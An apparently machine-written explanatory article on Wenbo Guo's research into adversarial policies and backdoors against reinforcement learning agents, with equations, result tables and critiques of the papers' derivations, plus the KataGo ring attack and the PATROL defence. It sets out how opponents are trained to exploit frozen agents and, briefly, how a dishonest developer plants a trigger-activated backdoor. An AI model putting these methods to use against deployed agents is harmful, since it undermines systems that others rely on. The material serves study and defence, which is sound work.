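# Wenbo Guo's research on adversarial policies and backdoors in reinforcement learning agents

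## How an opponent can attack a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, a piece of software called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Many of the tasks that researchers train agents for, from Go to driving, involve another player, which raises the question of whether someone who controls only that player can make a well-trained agent fail. Wenbo Guo, a computer security researcher, and colleagues at Penn State, UC Berkeley and elsewhere showed two ways to do it. An attacker can train an opponent to exploit the agent's weaknesses, or can plant a hidden behaviour in the agent during training that an opponent's moves later trigger.

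All of this work is joint. Guo shares first authorship equally with Xian Wu and Hua Wei on Wu, Guo and colleagues' *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a USENIX Security conference paper. He is sole first author of Guo, Wu and colleagues' *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. He is fourth of six authors on the hidden-behaviour paper, Wang, Javed and colleagues' *BACKDOORL* (2021). Guo took his PhD at Penn State under Xinyu Xing and was then a postdoc at Berkeley under Dawn Song. UC Santa Barbara (2024) announced his arrival that spring in its computer science department, where he is an assistant professor and holds the Zhu Chair. He now lists his interests as code reasoning by language models, AI agents for security work and the security of agents themselves, and he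 lists the reinforcement learning papers under previous work.

### A game as a learning problem

Most of the test games come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). The easiest to follow is You Shall Not Pass, in which two humanoid figures face each other in a physics simulator. The runner has to reach a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker has to stop it.

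The state of the game is the full physical situation at one instant. Each agent observes only part of it, namely the angles and velocities of its own joints, the forces on its own body, and the other agent's relative position and joint angles. An action is a setting for the 17 motorised joints. The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and here it is a neural network. At the end of the game, a runner that has crossed the line gets +1000 and the blocker gets −1000. If the runner fails, it gets −1000, and the blocker gets +1000 if it is still standing or 0 if it is on the ground.

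With the reward so far away, an agent needs some estimate of how well things are going in the meantime. The value function supplies it. It is the total discounted reward that a player can expect from a given state $s$ when it follows policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bansal and colleagues used 0.995, so a reward of +1000 for a win 100 steps ahead is worth about 606 now.

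The standard training algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays a batch of games. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage $A_t$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted, and then makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. The danger is overdoing it, because one batch can push the policy so far that it stops working. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes

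$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, once a good action has become 1.2 times as probable as before, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the change in probability.

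Bansal and colleagues trained the runner through self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier copies of themselves or, in an asymmetric game like this one, of their training partner. An untrained humanoid cannot walk, so they added a reward for basics such as standing and moving forward, and gradually removed it over roughly the first 10–15% of training. When each agent trained against the newest version of its rival, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better.

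The other games in this research need only a line each.

- Run to Goal uses the same field, but each agent has a goal behind the other and the first to arrive wins.
- Kick And Defend is a penalty shootout between a humanoid kicker and a humanoid goalkeeper.
- Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round ring, where each has to knock the other down or push it out.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies with eight motorised joints.
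- StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game about building an economy and an army; Guo and colleagues trained agents for a small map, with 165 ready-made actions to choose from.

The rewards in such contests are not quite zero-sum, though people tend to describe them that way: one player's gain is not always exactly the other's loss. A draw in Sumo penalizes both players by 1000, and a blocker who stops the runner but ends up on the ground gets no reward for it. Guo's ICML paper bases its attack on this departure from zero-sum rewards.

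### What the attacker has to control

An attacker can interfere with what the runner observes, the opponent it meets, or how it is trained.

The earliest attacks altered what the agent observes. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice, and in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to agents playing four Atari games. They trained policies with three algorithms and found all of them vulnerable, though some were less vulnerable than others. A disturbance designed against one policy also interfered with other policies for the same game, so an attacker does not need access to the exact network.

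The attacker needs a way to alter the victim's input, which is often unrealistic. In an online game, rewriting the pixels that an agent receives means breaking into the game server. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would take tens of thousands of hours of professional hacking, with no guarantee of success, while Guo and colleagues put it at thousands. Neither paper gives a source for its number, so both are best taken to mean only that the effort is large. Outside games the limits are physical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that a driver can change what another car's camera picks up by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's data feed but cannot edit anybody else's. Observation attacks are still possible in these settings, but they are difficult, and an attacker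 with that much access may have simpler options.

Attacking through the opponent is far easier. The attacker plays as the victim's opponent and makes only legal moves. He trains an adversarial policy, which is an opponent's policy meant to make one particular trained agent, the victim, fail. He doesn't need to see the victim's weights, but the victim must stay the same while he trains the policy, and he needs to play a great many games against it.

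The assumption that the victim doesn't change is fairly safe. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Wu and colleagues add that a game company cannot retrain its agent after every match, since retraining takes many games and can make the agent worse against ordinary players. The assumption that an attacker can practice against the victim without limit is less safe. This is easy with a downloaded copy of the victim but harder against a live service that can limit or monitor its players.

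The last way to attack an agent is through its training. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who hires a developer to train an agent, or downloads one ready-made. A dishonest developer can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The user could spot a suspicious branch in program code but cannot find the behaviour by reading millions of network weights. To show the trigger, most earlier backdoors in reinforcement learning required the attacker to change the victim's observations directly, which brings back the access problem. In *BACKDOORL* the trigger is a move by the opponent, so the attacker has to control the training and later the opponent in the game.

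### Training an opponent that wins lying down

Guo's two papers on adversarial policies start from the attack of Gleave and colleagues, and use it as the baseline to beat. The idea is short. A game with two learning players is hard to analyse, because each player's best move depends on what the other is about to become. Freeze the victim, however, and it turns into part of the scenery. Write $T$ for the rule that gives the next state from the current state $s$ and both players' actions, and let $\alpha$ stand for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim. The adversary then faces a one-player problem with the rule

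$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

The victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is now a fixed part of the environment, so it affects both the next state and the adversary's reward. The attacker cannot write down the new transition rule because he does not know $\pi_\nu$, but reinforcement learning does not require it. He can train the adversary with PPO on games against the victim.

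Gleave and colleagues used policies released by Bansal's group as victims. Those policies had been trained through self-play for between 680 and 1360 million timesteps. Each adversary was trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or tie.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games against the runner, while the normal blocker from self-play won 47%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could have gone past, fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick And Defend did not stand up either. In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable pose in the middle of the ring. One of the three Sumo Humans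 victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary self-play opponents did. The adversaries' results are for the best of five training runs per victim, so an attacker who trains only once will usually do worse.

The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having less of the victim's observation to manipulate. A humanoid victim observes 24 numbers describing the adversary's joint positions, while an ant observes only 15. They may be right, but an ant also has four legs and is presumably harder to topple, so comparing ants with humanoids can't separate the two explanations.

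To make the runner collapse, an opponent's behavior must be optimized and not just unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. In Kick And Defend they won as many as 30–50%, so the kicker often misses even when nobody is really defending. In recordings of activity inside the victims' networks, the adversary produced patterns that were very unlikely by the standard of normal games, but random movement produced patterns almost as unlikely and did little harm.

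In their most telling experiment, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim, a runner, by replacing only the part of its input that describes the opponent's position with a constant, a typical starting position. Blinding the runner raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. Against the adversarial blocker, however, the blinded runner won 99% of games, while the sighted runner had lost 86%. Blinding the runner could hardly have helped if the adversary had been winning by physical obstruction, so the harm comes from what the runner observes. The attacker therefore gets the effect of an observation attack using only the posture of its own figure.

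Guo and colleagues later repeated the test on their own rerun of this attack, setting the part of the victim's input that describes the opponent to zero. The runner's win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from 48% to 97%, and the kicker's in Kick And Defend rose from 45% to 97%. The rerun attack was weaker than the original, since the runner that could see its opponent won 48% of games, compared with 14% in the original. This may be partly because the original figure came from the best of five runs. In Sumo Humans, the share of games the victim won or tied barely changed, from 65% to 68%, and its outright wins fell from 34% to 12%. The results therefore strongly support the explanation that the attack works through misleading observations in the first two games, but leave it doubtful for sumo.

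### Why success at self-play was no protection

Programs trained to beat one fixed victim succeeded, even though self-play was supposed to prevent this. The victims had no obvious weakness and beat a range of opponents, including ones they had not trained with.

Trained agents are vulnerable partly because self-play exposes them to a narrow range of opponents. The runner practised against past versions of one blocker, all of them learning to stand and block, so it never faced one lying twisted on the floor. The rewards probably kept self-play from finding such a blocker. Under the rewards that Bansal and colleagues used, a blocker gets 1000 for winning on its feet, 0 for winning without standing, and −1000 for losing. A blocker that never stands up and wins 86% of its games therefore averages −140, while one that wins only 47%, always on its feet, averages −60. Self-play thus favours the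 standing blocker, even though an attacker who cares only whether the runner fails would prefer the fallen one.

Self-play also relies on the assumption that players can be ranked by skill, so that an agent that beats strong players will also beat weak ones. In the blinding test, however, the sighted runner does better than the blinded one against a normal blocker but far worse against the adversarial one, so which runner is better depends on the opponent.

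The theory's guarantee holds only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a zero-sum game, a runner at equilibrium would do no worse against any other blocker than against its partner. The rise in the blocker's win rate from 47% to 86% shows that this pair, scored by wins and losses, was not at equilibrium. Self-play with neural networks may never settle, or may settle at a local equilibrium, where a player cannot gain from small changes to its policy but might gain from large ones, which an adversary starting from random weights can make.

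This also lets researchers use the attack to test an agent. The runner's win rate against a worst-case opponent is unknown, but it can't be higher than the 14% it achieved against this one. A stronger adversary would lower that limit, and Guo and his co-authors set out to train one.

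## Training an opponent to exploit a fixed agent

The attack of Gleave and colleagues uses PPO to train the adversary and rewards it only for winning, so nothing in the training directs it towards the victim's weaknesses. Guo's two papers add that direction by also rewarding the adversary for changing the victim's actions in one paper and for reducing the victim's reward in the other.

### Rewarding changes in the victim's actions

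Wu and colleagues assume that self-play has brought the victim's usual action close to the best one available. If so, an opponent that gets the victim to act differently in almost the same situation will usually make it act worse. Let $o$ and $a$ be the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, and $\hat o$ and $\hat a$ what they would have been if the adversary had followed its updated policy. Wu and colleagues add this term to PPO's objective:

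$$L_{ad}=\|\hat a-a\|_1-\|\hat o-o\|_1$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all components. The adversary scores well by changing the victim's action a lot and its observation only a little.

The attacker doesn't have the victim's network and cannot rerun a recorded game with a different move, so he trains two stand-in networks on the recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The other predicts the victim's action from its observation. Feeding the first network's prediction into the second gives an estimate of how the victim would have responded to a move the adversary never made. To train them, the attacker has to know what the victim observes and does at every step, which the earlier attack did not require. Imitating the victim's network seems to weaken the attack little, since the win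 rates stayed about the same when Wu and colleagues used the real one.

The extra term is only useful when the victim's action depends on the adversary, so Wu and colleagues recompute the term's weight at every step. They use the gradients of the imitated policy $F$ to calculate how strongly each input affects the action. They then keep only the inputs that describe the adversary, scaled by those strengths, and measure the distance $I$ that the predicted action moves. The weight is $\lambda=1/(1+I)$, so it is high when the inputs about the adversary are almost enough to reproduce the victim's action.

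Guo and his coauthors tested the attack on You Shall Not Pass and on a simulated game of Pong, with eight random starts each. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won about 60% of games on average, compared with 50% for the earlier attack. It reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training steps, while the earlier attack needed 20 million. In Pong, the adversary won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the earlier attack.

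In the game You Shall Not Pass, the whole gain came from the weighting, with which the blocker won 60% of games on average over eight runs. With a constant weight it won about 50%, no better than with the old attack, and with random weights only about 40%. Gleave and colleagues reported 86% with the old attack, but that was their best run rather than an average.

In August 2020, before either paper came out, Xing, Guo and colleagues presented this idea in *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat. They also presented a second idea, which was to train the adversary to lower the victim's reward as well as raise its own. In their example of resource collection, an adversary trained only to raise its own reward learns to collect more, while one also trained to lower the victim's reward learns to get in the victim's way. Penn State's *IST researchers exploit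 vulnerabilities of AI-powered game bots* described the defeated StarCraft II opponent as a "world-class AI bot". That seems generous, because the StarCraft victim in the ICML paper was an agent the researchers had trained themselves, and the evidence of its strength is that it beat the game's seven rule-based bots more than 94% of the time.

### When a higher reward does not hurt the victim

The ICML paper works out the second idea. In a zero-sum game an adversary that raises its own reward must lower the victim's, but in a general-sum game it need not. You Shall Not Pass is an example, because a blocker that wins lying down gets nothing while the runner still gets −1000. For the standing and fallen blockers compared earlier, the average rewards are:

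| Blocker | Blocker's reward | Runner's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands, wins 47% | −60 | +60 | −120 |
| Lies down, wins 86% | −140 | −720 | +580 |

An attacker who maximized the blocker's own reward would choose the standing blocker, even though the runner would win most games against it. To maximize the difference between the two players' rewards, he would choose the blocker on the floor. StarCraft II is even further from zero-sum because both players also earn rewards during the game for gathering resources and killing enemies, so two players who mine without fighting both do well.

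Guo and colleagues therefore train the adversary's policy, with network weights $\theta$, to maximize the difference between the two players' values:

$$\max_\theta\;\big(V^{\alpha}_{\pi_\theta}(s)-V^{\nu}_{\pi_\theta}(s)\big)$$

The attacker can estimate the second term without seeing the victim's observations. Once the victim is frozen, only the adversary's policy can change how games unfold, so the victim's value depends on that policy too. The attacker can therefore train a second value network that predicts the victim's future reward from the adversary's observations. The proof in the supplement treats the probability of the victim's action as a constant, which is wrong in general because it varies with the state. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives a sound proof of the same conclusion by averaging over the victim's possible actions.

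To train the second network, the attacker has to see the victim's reward at every step. Guo and colleagues call this reasonable because anyone can see who won and, they argue, both players have access to statistics such as resources collected. The claim about statistics is doubtful for a live StarCraft match, where each player normally sees only the part of the map near its own units. As a fallback, they suggest training the adversary where the rewards are visible and then using it elsewhere.

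### The bound and the clipped objective

The attacker has games played under the old policy $\pi$ and wants to know how a new policy $\pi'$ would do. Guo and colleagues adapt a result from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. For each player $i$, they estimate the new value by

$$L^i(\pi')=V^i_\pi(s)+\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^i_\pi(s,a)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which games under the old policy visit state $s$, and $A^i_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage to player $i$ when the adversary takes action $a$. The estimate uses the new action probabilities but the old visiting frequencies, so it gets worse as the policies move apart. Let $D$ be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in any state, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. TRPO supplies a lower bound on the adversary's value, and Guo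 and colleagues prove a matching upper bound on the victim's:

$$V^\alpha_{\pi'}\ge L^\alpha(\pi')-C_1D,\qquad V^\nu_{\pi'}\le L^\nu(\pi')+C_2D,\qquad C_2=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^\nu_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$V^\alpha_{\pi'}-V^\nu_{\pi'}\;\ge\;L^\alpha(\pi')-L^\nu(\pi')-(C_1+C_2)D$$

If the policy doesn't change, $D$ is zero and the two sides are equal. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side therefore raises the true difference by at least as much. Guo and colleagues call this guarantee of steady improvement "monotonicity."

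They print the constant as $C_1-C_2$, however, in both the paper and the supplement. That is an algebra error, since subtracting an upper bound from a lower bound adds the two penalties. A footnote argues that $C_1-C_2$ is positive because training pushes the adversary's value above the victim's. This doesn't follow, because the constants depend on the size of the largest advantages and not on which player is ahead. The error probably made no difference in practice. With $\gamma=0.995$, $C_2$ is about 159,000 times the victim's largest advantage, and a penalty of that size would hardly let the policy move. Guo and colleagues drop it, as is usual, and limit the change with PPO's clipping instead:

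$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho_tA^\alpha_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A^\alpha_t)-\min(\rho_tA^\nu_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A^\nu_t)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)$ is short for $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)$.

The victim's term has a more serious problem. PPO takes the smaller of two values to keep its estimate of improvement conservative, but the minus sign in front of this term makes the smaller value the more optimistic choice. The conservative form is $-\max(\rho_tA^\nu_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A^\nu_t)$. Suppose an action hurts the victim, with $A^\nu_t=-1$, and the update has made it twice as probable, so $\rho_t=2$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the conservative form equals 1.2, while the printed form equals 2 and keeps growing as the action becomes more probable. If the update has instead mistakenly made this useful action much less probable, the printed term is flat and provides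 no gradient to correct the mistake. The adversary's own term is still clipped normally, which restrains the update somewhat. The same formula appears in both the paper and the supplement, so it is probably not a typesetting error, though the experiments may still have used a correct version.

A simpler method avoids both problems. The difference between two expected sums of rewards is the expected sum of the differences, so $V^\alpha-V^\nu$ is the adversary's value function in a one-player problem where the reward at each step is $r^\alpha-r^\nu$. An attacker could use unmodified PPO with that reward, and the standard theory would apply without a new proof.

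Guo and colleagues compared their method with one that subtracts the output of a network estimating the victim's value, without a bound. That alternative did worse than the earlier attack in four of the five games and never won or tied in StarCraft. They conclude that monotonicity is essential. The comparison shows that treating the victim's reward carelessly can be worse than ignoring it, but PPO trained on the reward difference would have been a fairer test of whether the new derivation was needed.

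### How much stronger the attack is

Guo and colleagues ran both attacks six times per game. The table gives the mean gain in the adversary's win rate and the p-value of a paired t-test. For Sumo Ants, the gain is in the adversary's non-loss rate (games won or tied). The last two columns show how often the victim won against an ordinary opponent and against the new adversary.

| Game | Gain over earlier attack (points) | p-value | Victim's wins, ordinary opponent | Victim's wins, new adversary |
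|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 8.2 | 0.002 | 12% | 14% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 24.1 | 0.003 | 60% | 26% |
| Sumo Humans | 14.6 | 0.007 | 75% | 22% |
| Sumo Ants | 37.5 | <0.001 | 34% | 15% |
| StarCraft II | 56.9 | 0.002 | 46% | 1% |

The main result is in StarCraft, where the new adversary won 98% of games and the earlier one 31%, each at the peak of its averaged training curve. The Kick And Defend result is much less impressive than a reader would expect from its p-value, because an ordinary goalkeeper was just as hard for the kicker to beat.

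In the four robot games, the choice of victims also favors the new attack. For each game, Guo and colleagues trained an adversary with the earlier attack, played it against the agents that other researchers had released, and chose the agent that did best against it as the victim. The victims were therefore strong, but they were selected for resisting the method that the new attack was meant to beat.

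The extra value network and longer objective make training take about 1.4 times as long. Training on Kick And Defend took 32 hours on a 32-processor server, compared with 23 hours for the earlier attack. Giving the victim's term up to four times the weight of the adversary's made little difference.

An adversary trained against one victim also works against others to a degree. Guo and colleagues took the strongest of the six adversaries in each game and played it against an agent it had not trained against. These adversaries won or tied 60–92% of matches, compared with 45–74% for the earlier attack, which did slightly better in You Shall Not Pass. They give no figure for an ordinary player against the same agents, so some of these wins and ties may come from normal play.

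A second transfer test is more relevant to real attackers, who may have only limited practice against the agent they want to beat. Guo and colleagues trained adversaries against mediocre agents, which had less self-play training and won only 18% of games against the well-trained victims. The resulting blocker still won 77% of games against the well-trained runner, and the StarCraft adversary won 90% against the well-trained agent. An attacker may therefore be able to train against a rough imitation of the target.

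Later attacks returned to modelling the victim, as Wu and colleagues had done. Bui and colleagues train an imitator to copy the victim and to reduce the adversary's reward, so the adversary practises against a slightly tougher version of its target. They report higher non-loss rates than earlier methods in the four simulated robot games. In *Curiosity in Adversarial Policy*, Gong, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) train a network to estimate the victim's value function and use the network's internal activity to reward the adversary for exploring. They report that their attack matches or beats the best earlier ones.

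### Confusing the victim, using the rules or playing better

In Sumo Ants, the adversary hardly ever wins, but it avoids losing in about 88% of games. It learned to jump out of the ring without touching its opponent, which the game counts as a draw. The ant trained with the earlier attack stands still instead.

The rewards explain the difference. A draw gives both players −1000, the same as a loss gives the loser, so an adversary that maximizes only its own reward gains nothing by drawing instead of losing. If it maximizes the difference between its reward and its opponent's, a win is worth 2000, a draw 0 and a loss −2000, so an ant that can't topple its opponent does far better to jump. Guo and colleagues call this exploiting the game's unfairness, though it is a loophole in the scoring.

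The blinding test helps distinguish an opponent that jumps off the arena in Sumo Ants from one that tricks a runner into falling over. Guo and colleagues also ran it against their new adversaries. Blinding the victim raised its non-loss rate from 14% to 94% in Kick And Defend and from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversaries win by confusing the victim. In Sumo Ants the rate rose only from 86% to 87%, as expected, since the opponent jumps off whatever the victim sees.

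Sumo Humans falls in between, with a rise from 53% to 67% but hardly any more wins. Xing and colleagues describe an adversary in that game that waits near the edge and lures the victim over it. This tactic relies partly on what the victim sees, but it is also a good sumo strategy.

In StarCraft, blinding the victim to its opponent raised its non-loss rate only from 2% to 24%, and the blinded victim won just 4% of games. The victim can evidently still play blinded, because against the earlier attack's adversary, blinding raised its non-loss rate from 64% to 98% and its win rate from 18% to 65%. The most likely explanation, which Guo and colleagues also raise, is that the new adversary wins mostly by being the stronger player. It also won or tied 92% of games against a different StarCraft agent, which fits this explanation. The StarCraft result is therefore the paper's weakest evidence for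 a hidden flaw of the kind that makes a runner collapse, even though it is the paper's largest number.

### Was the comparison fair?

The paper's supplement reproduces a reviewer's objection to the baseline. The reviewer wrote that Gleave and colleagues meant to train policies that minimize the victim's reward, not ones that maximize their own. The two goals coincide in a nearly zero-sum game but not in StarCraft, so the reviewer argued that the fair baseline would be an adversary trained to minimize the victim's reward. The reviewer also thought "adversarial" was the wrong word for an agent that pursues its own reward as well, and suggested "hostile".

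Guo and colleagues replied with an experiment in which the adversary only minimizes the victim's reward. In the two sumo games, this adversary was about as good as their full method, or better, at keeping the victim from winning, but it won fewer games itself. In StarCraft it never won or tied. They suggest that because the players start in opposite corners, an adversary that neglects its own economy reaches the victim's base too late and too weak to do any damage. This is plausible, but this version of the attack uses only the victim's term, which has the doubtful clipping, so the baseline was handicapped if the experiments used the formula as printed.

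Another experiment in the supplement addresses the objection more directly. Guo and colleagues removed StarCraft's intermediate rewards, leaving only 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which makes the game zero-sum. The earlier attack then did about as well as the new one, at around 98%. This is expected in theory, because in a zero-sum game the difference between the players' values is twice the adversary's own value.

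Guo and colleagues present it as a limitation that seldom matters, since most real games are not zero-sum. But an attacker chooses the rewards for his own agent, so he can ignore the resource points and reward only the result, as Gleave and colleagues did when they trained their adversaries. The gap between 31% and 98% therefore reflects the reward given to the earlier attack more than any limit of that attack. The new method's clear advantage in StarCraft is speed, since it converged after 0.8 million iterations with the intermediate rewards and needed 1.6 million without them. Guo and colleagues could not test the robot games without intermediate rewards, because agents there don't learn to stand or run without them.

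The experiments also don't show how well the attack would work against a victim that learns. The closest test used a kicker that picked one of two fixed policies at random before each game but never adapted, and the adversary still won about 80% of games. Guo and colleagues used a small StarCraft map because an earlier team had needed about two days and more than 3,000 processors to train a single agent on a full-sized one. They expect the result to carry over to full-sized maps with longer training, but they did not test this.

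## Retraining the victim and training towards an equilibrium

A developer who learns that an adversary beats an agent can train the agent further on games against that adversary. Guo and his co-authors recommended this method, called adversarial retraining, but argued two years later that it was not enough.

### Retraining on a mix of games

In their ICML paper, Guo and colleagues retrained each victim on an equal mix of normal games and games against an adversary. They did this once with their own adversary and once with the older attack of Gleave and colleagues, then played each retrained victim against both. The table gives the victim's non-loss rate in percent.

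| Game | Original victim, new attack | Retrained on new, against new | Retrained on new, against older | Retrained on older, against new | Retrained on older, against older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 26 | 68 | 66 | 35 | 73 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 91 |
| Sumo Humans | 63 | 90 | 82 | 71 | 80 |
| Sumo Ants | 97 | 98 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 89 | 99 | 4 | 87 |

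The choice of adversary for retraining matters most in StarCraft and hardly at all in You Shall Not Pass. In StarCraft, a victim retrained on the new attack holds out against both attacks, while one retrained on the older attack still loses almost every game to the new one. Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain on the strongest adversary they can find.

Retraining barely changed the result in Sumo Ants, whatever the mix of games. The retrained victim avoided losing in 98% of games, but the original victim had already done so in 97%. The original victim won only 15%, because the adversary forces draws by jumping out of the ring. The obvious remedy is to change the scoring rule.

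After retraining, the victims played about as well as before, or better, against an ordinary opponent. The runner's win rate went from 60% to 59% and the kicker's stayed at 12%. The StarCraft agent's rose from 46% to 83%, which fits the earlier suspicion that the StarCraft adversary wins mostly by playing better, since practice against a stronger player would improve the agent.

When retraining the victim, Guo and colleagues varied the share of adversarial games from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. In general, a higher share made the victim more robust to the attack but weaker in normal play. In You Shall Not Pass and Kick And Defend, a share of 10% already helped. They found no share that was best for every game.

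All the adversaries in these tests had trained against the original victim. A real attacker could train a new adversary against the repaired victim.

### Why repeated retraining may never settle

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) reject retraining for this reason. The developer could retrain after each new attack, but the paper uses a children's game to show that repeated retraining need not converge.

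In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The victim wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the victim plays heads with probability $p$ and the adversary with probability $q$, the victim's average reward is

$$V(p,q)=(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Suppose the victim starts at $p=0.4$. The adversary's best reply is always heads, and the victim loses an average of 0.2 per game. The developer retrains the victim against this adversary, so the victim learns to play heads too. The adversary trains again and switches to tails, the victim follows, the adversary goes back to heads, and the cycle repeats forever.

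The repairs have also made the victim worse. The original victim could lose at most 0.2 per game on average, while each repaired version loses 1 per game to the next adversary. Retraining never reaches the safe policy, $p=0.5$, which makes $V$ zero whatever the adversary does.

Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds of retraining on You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and a simple mathematical game, and the retraining did not settle in any of them. In the coin example, each player trains only against the latest opponent and forgets the earlier ones. This exaggerates the problem, because a developer can keep old adversaries in the training mix.

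### Retraining a superhuman Go program

The best evidence on whether that is enough comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play. It searches ahead before each move, and its strength depends on how many positions it visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. (Tony Wang is not the Lun Wang of *BACKDOORL*.) Their attacker has more access than Guo's because he can run the victim's network on any position.

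Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They blocked the trick with a fixed rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Next they trained a new adversary against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level far above the best human players, although amateurs beat the adversary easily. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

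KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a retrained network at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against retrained networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued training KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, and then trained the adversary against the updated KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that hadn't trained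 against the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computation for training as the victim.

In Go, both sides kept beating their rival's earlier versions, so they were not switching endlessly between the same strategies, as players do in matching pennies. But the attacker kept finding new variants of the ring, and KataGo's defence against one did not carry over to the next. A human who has understood the trick can deal with all of them.

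Retraining made attacks harder. When the final KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program with the same amount of search. But retraining doesn't produce an agent that nobody can reliably beat.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but the new program still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. This makes self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability. They suggest using training methods that aim for an equilibrium instead of self-play, but they did not test any.

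### How PATROL looks for an equilibrium

PATROL is a method of this kind. Write $V(\pi,\sigma)$ for the first player's value when it uses policy $\pi$ and its opponent uses $\sigma$. In a zero-sum game, a pair $(\pi_*,\sigma_*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for all other policies,

$$V(\pi,\sigma_*)\;\le\;V(\pi_*,\sigma_*)\;\le\;V(\pi_*,\sigma)$$

The right-hand inequality provides the defence, because it means that if a developer releases $\pi_*$, no opponent, however the attacker trains it, can push the agent's value below $V(\pi_*,\sigma_*)$. In matching pennies this value is 0, at $p=q=0.5$.

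To search for such a pair, Guo and colleagues train a small population of policies:

1. Create $K$ pairs of policies, each with one policy for each player.
2. For each pair, find the opponent in the population that does most damage to the first player's policy $\pi_k$, and call it $\sigma_v$. Likewise find the strongest opponent of $\sigma_k$, and call it $\pi_u$.
3. Freeze these opponents, and use PPO to train $\pi_k$ against $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_k$ against $\pi_u$.
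4. Update a network that estimates the first player's value from recorded games. The second player's value is the same number with the sign reversed.
5. Repeat many times, then play all the policies against each other and release the strongest for each player.

The method is meant to close the gap

$$E=V(\pi_u,\sigma_k)-V(\pi_k,\sigma_v)$$

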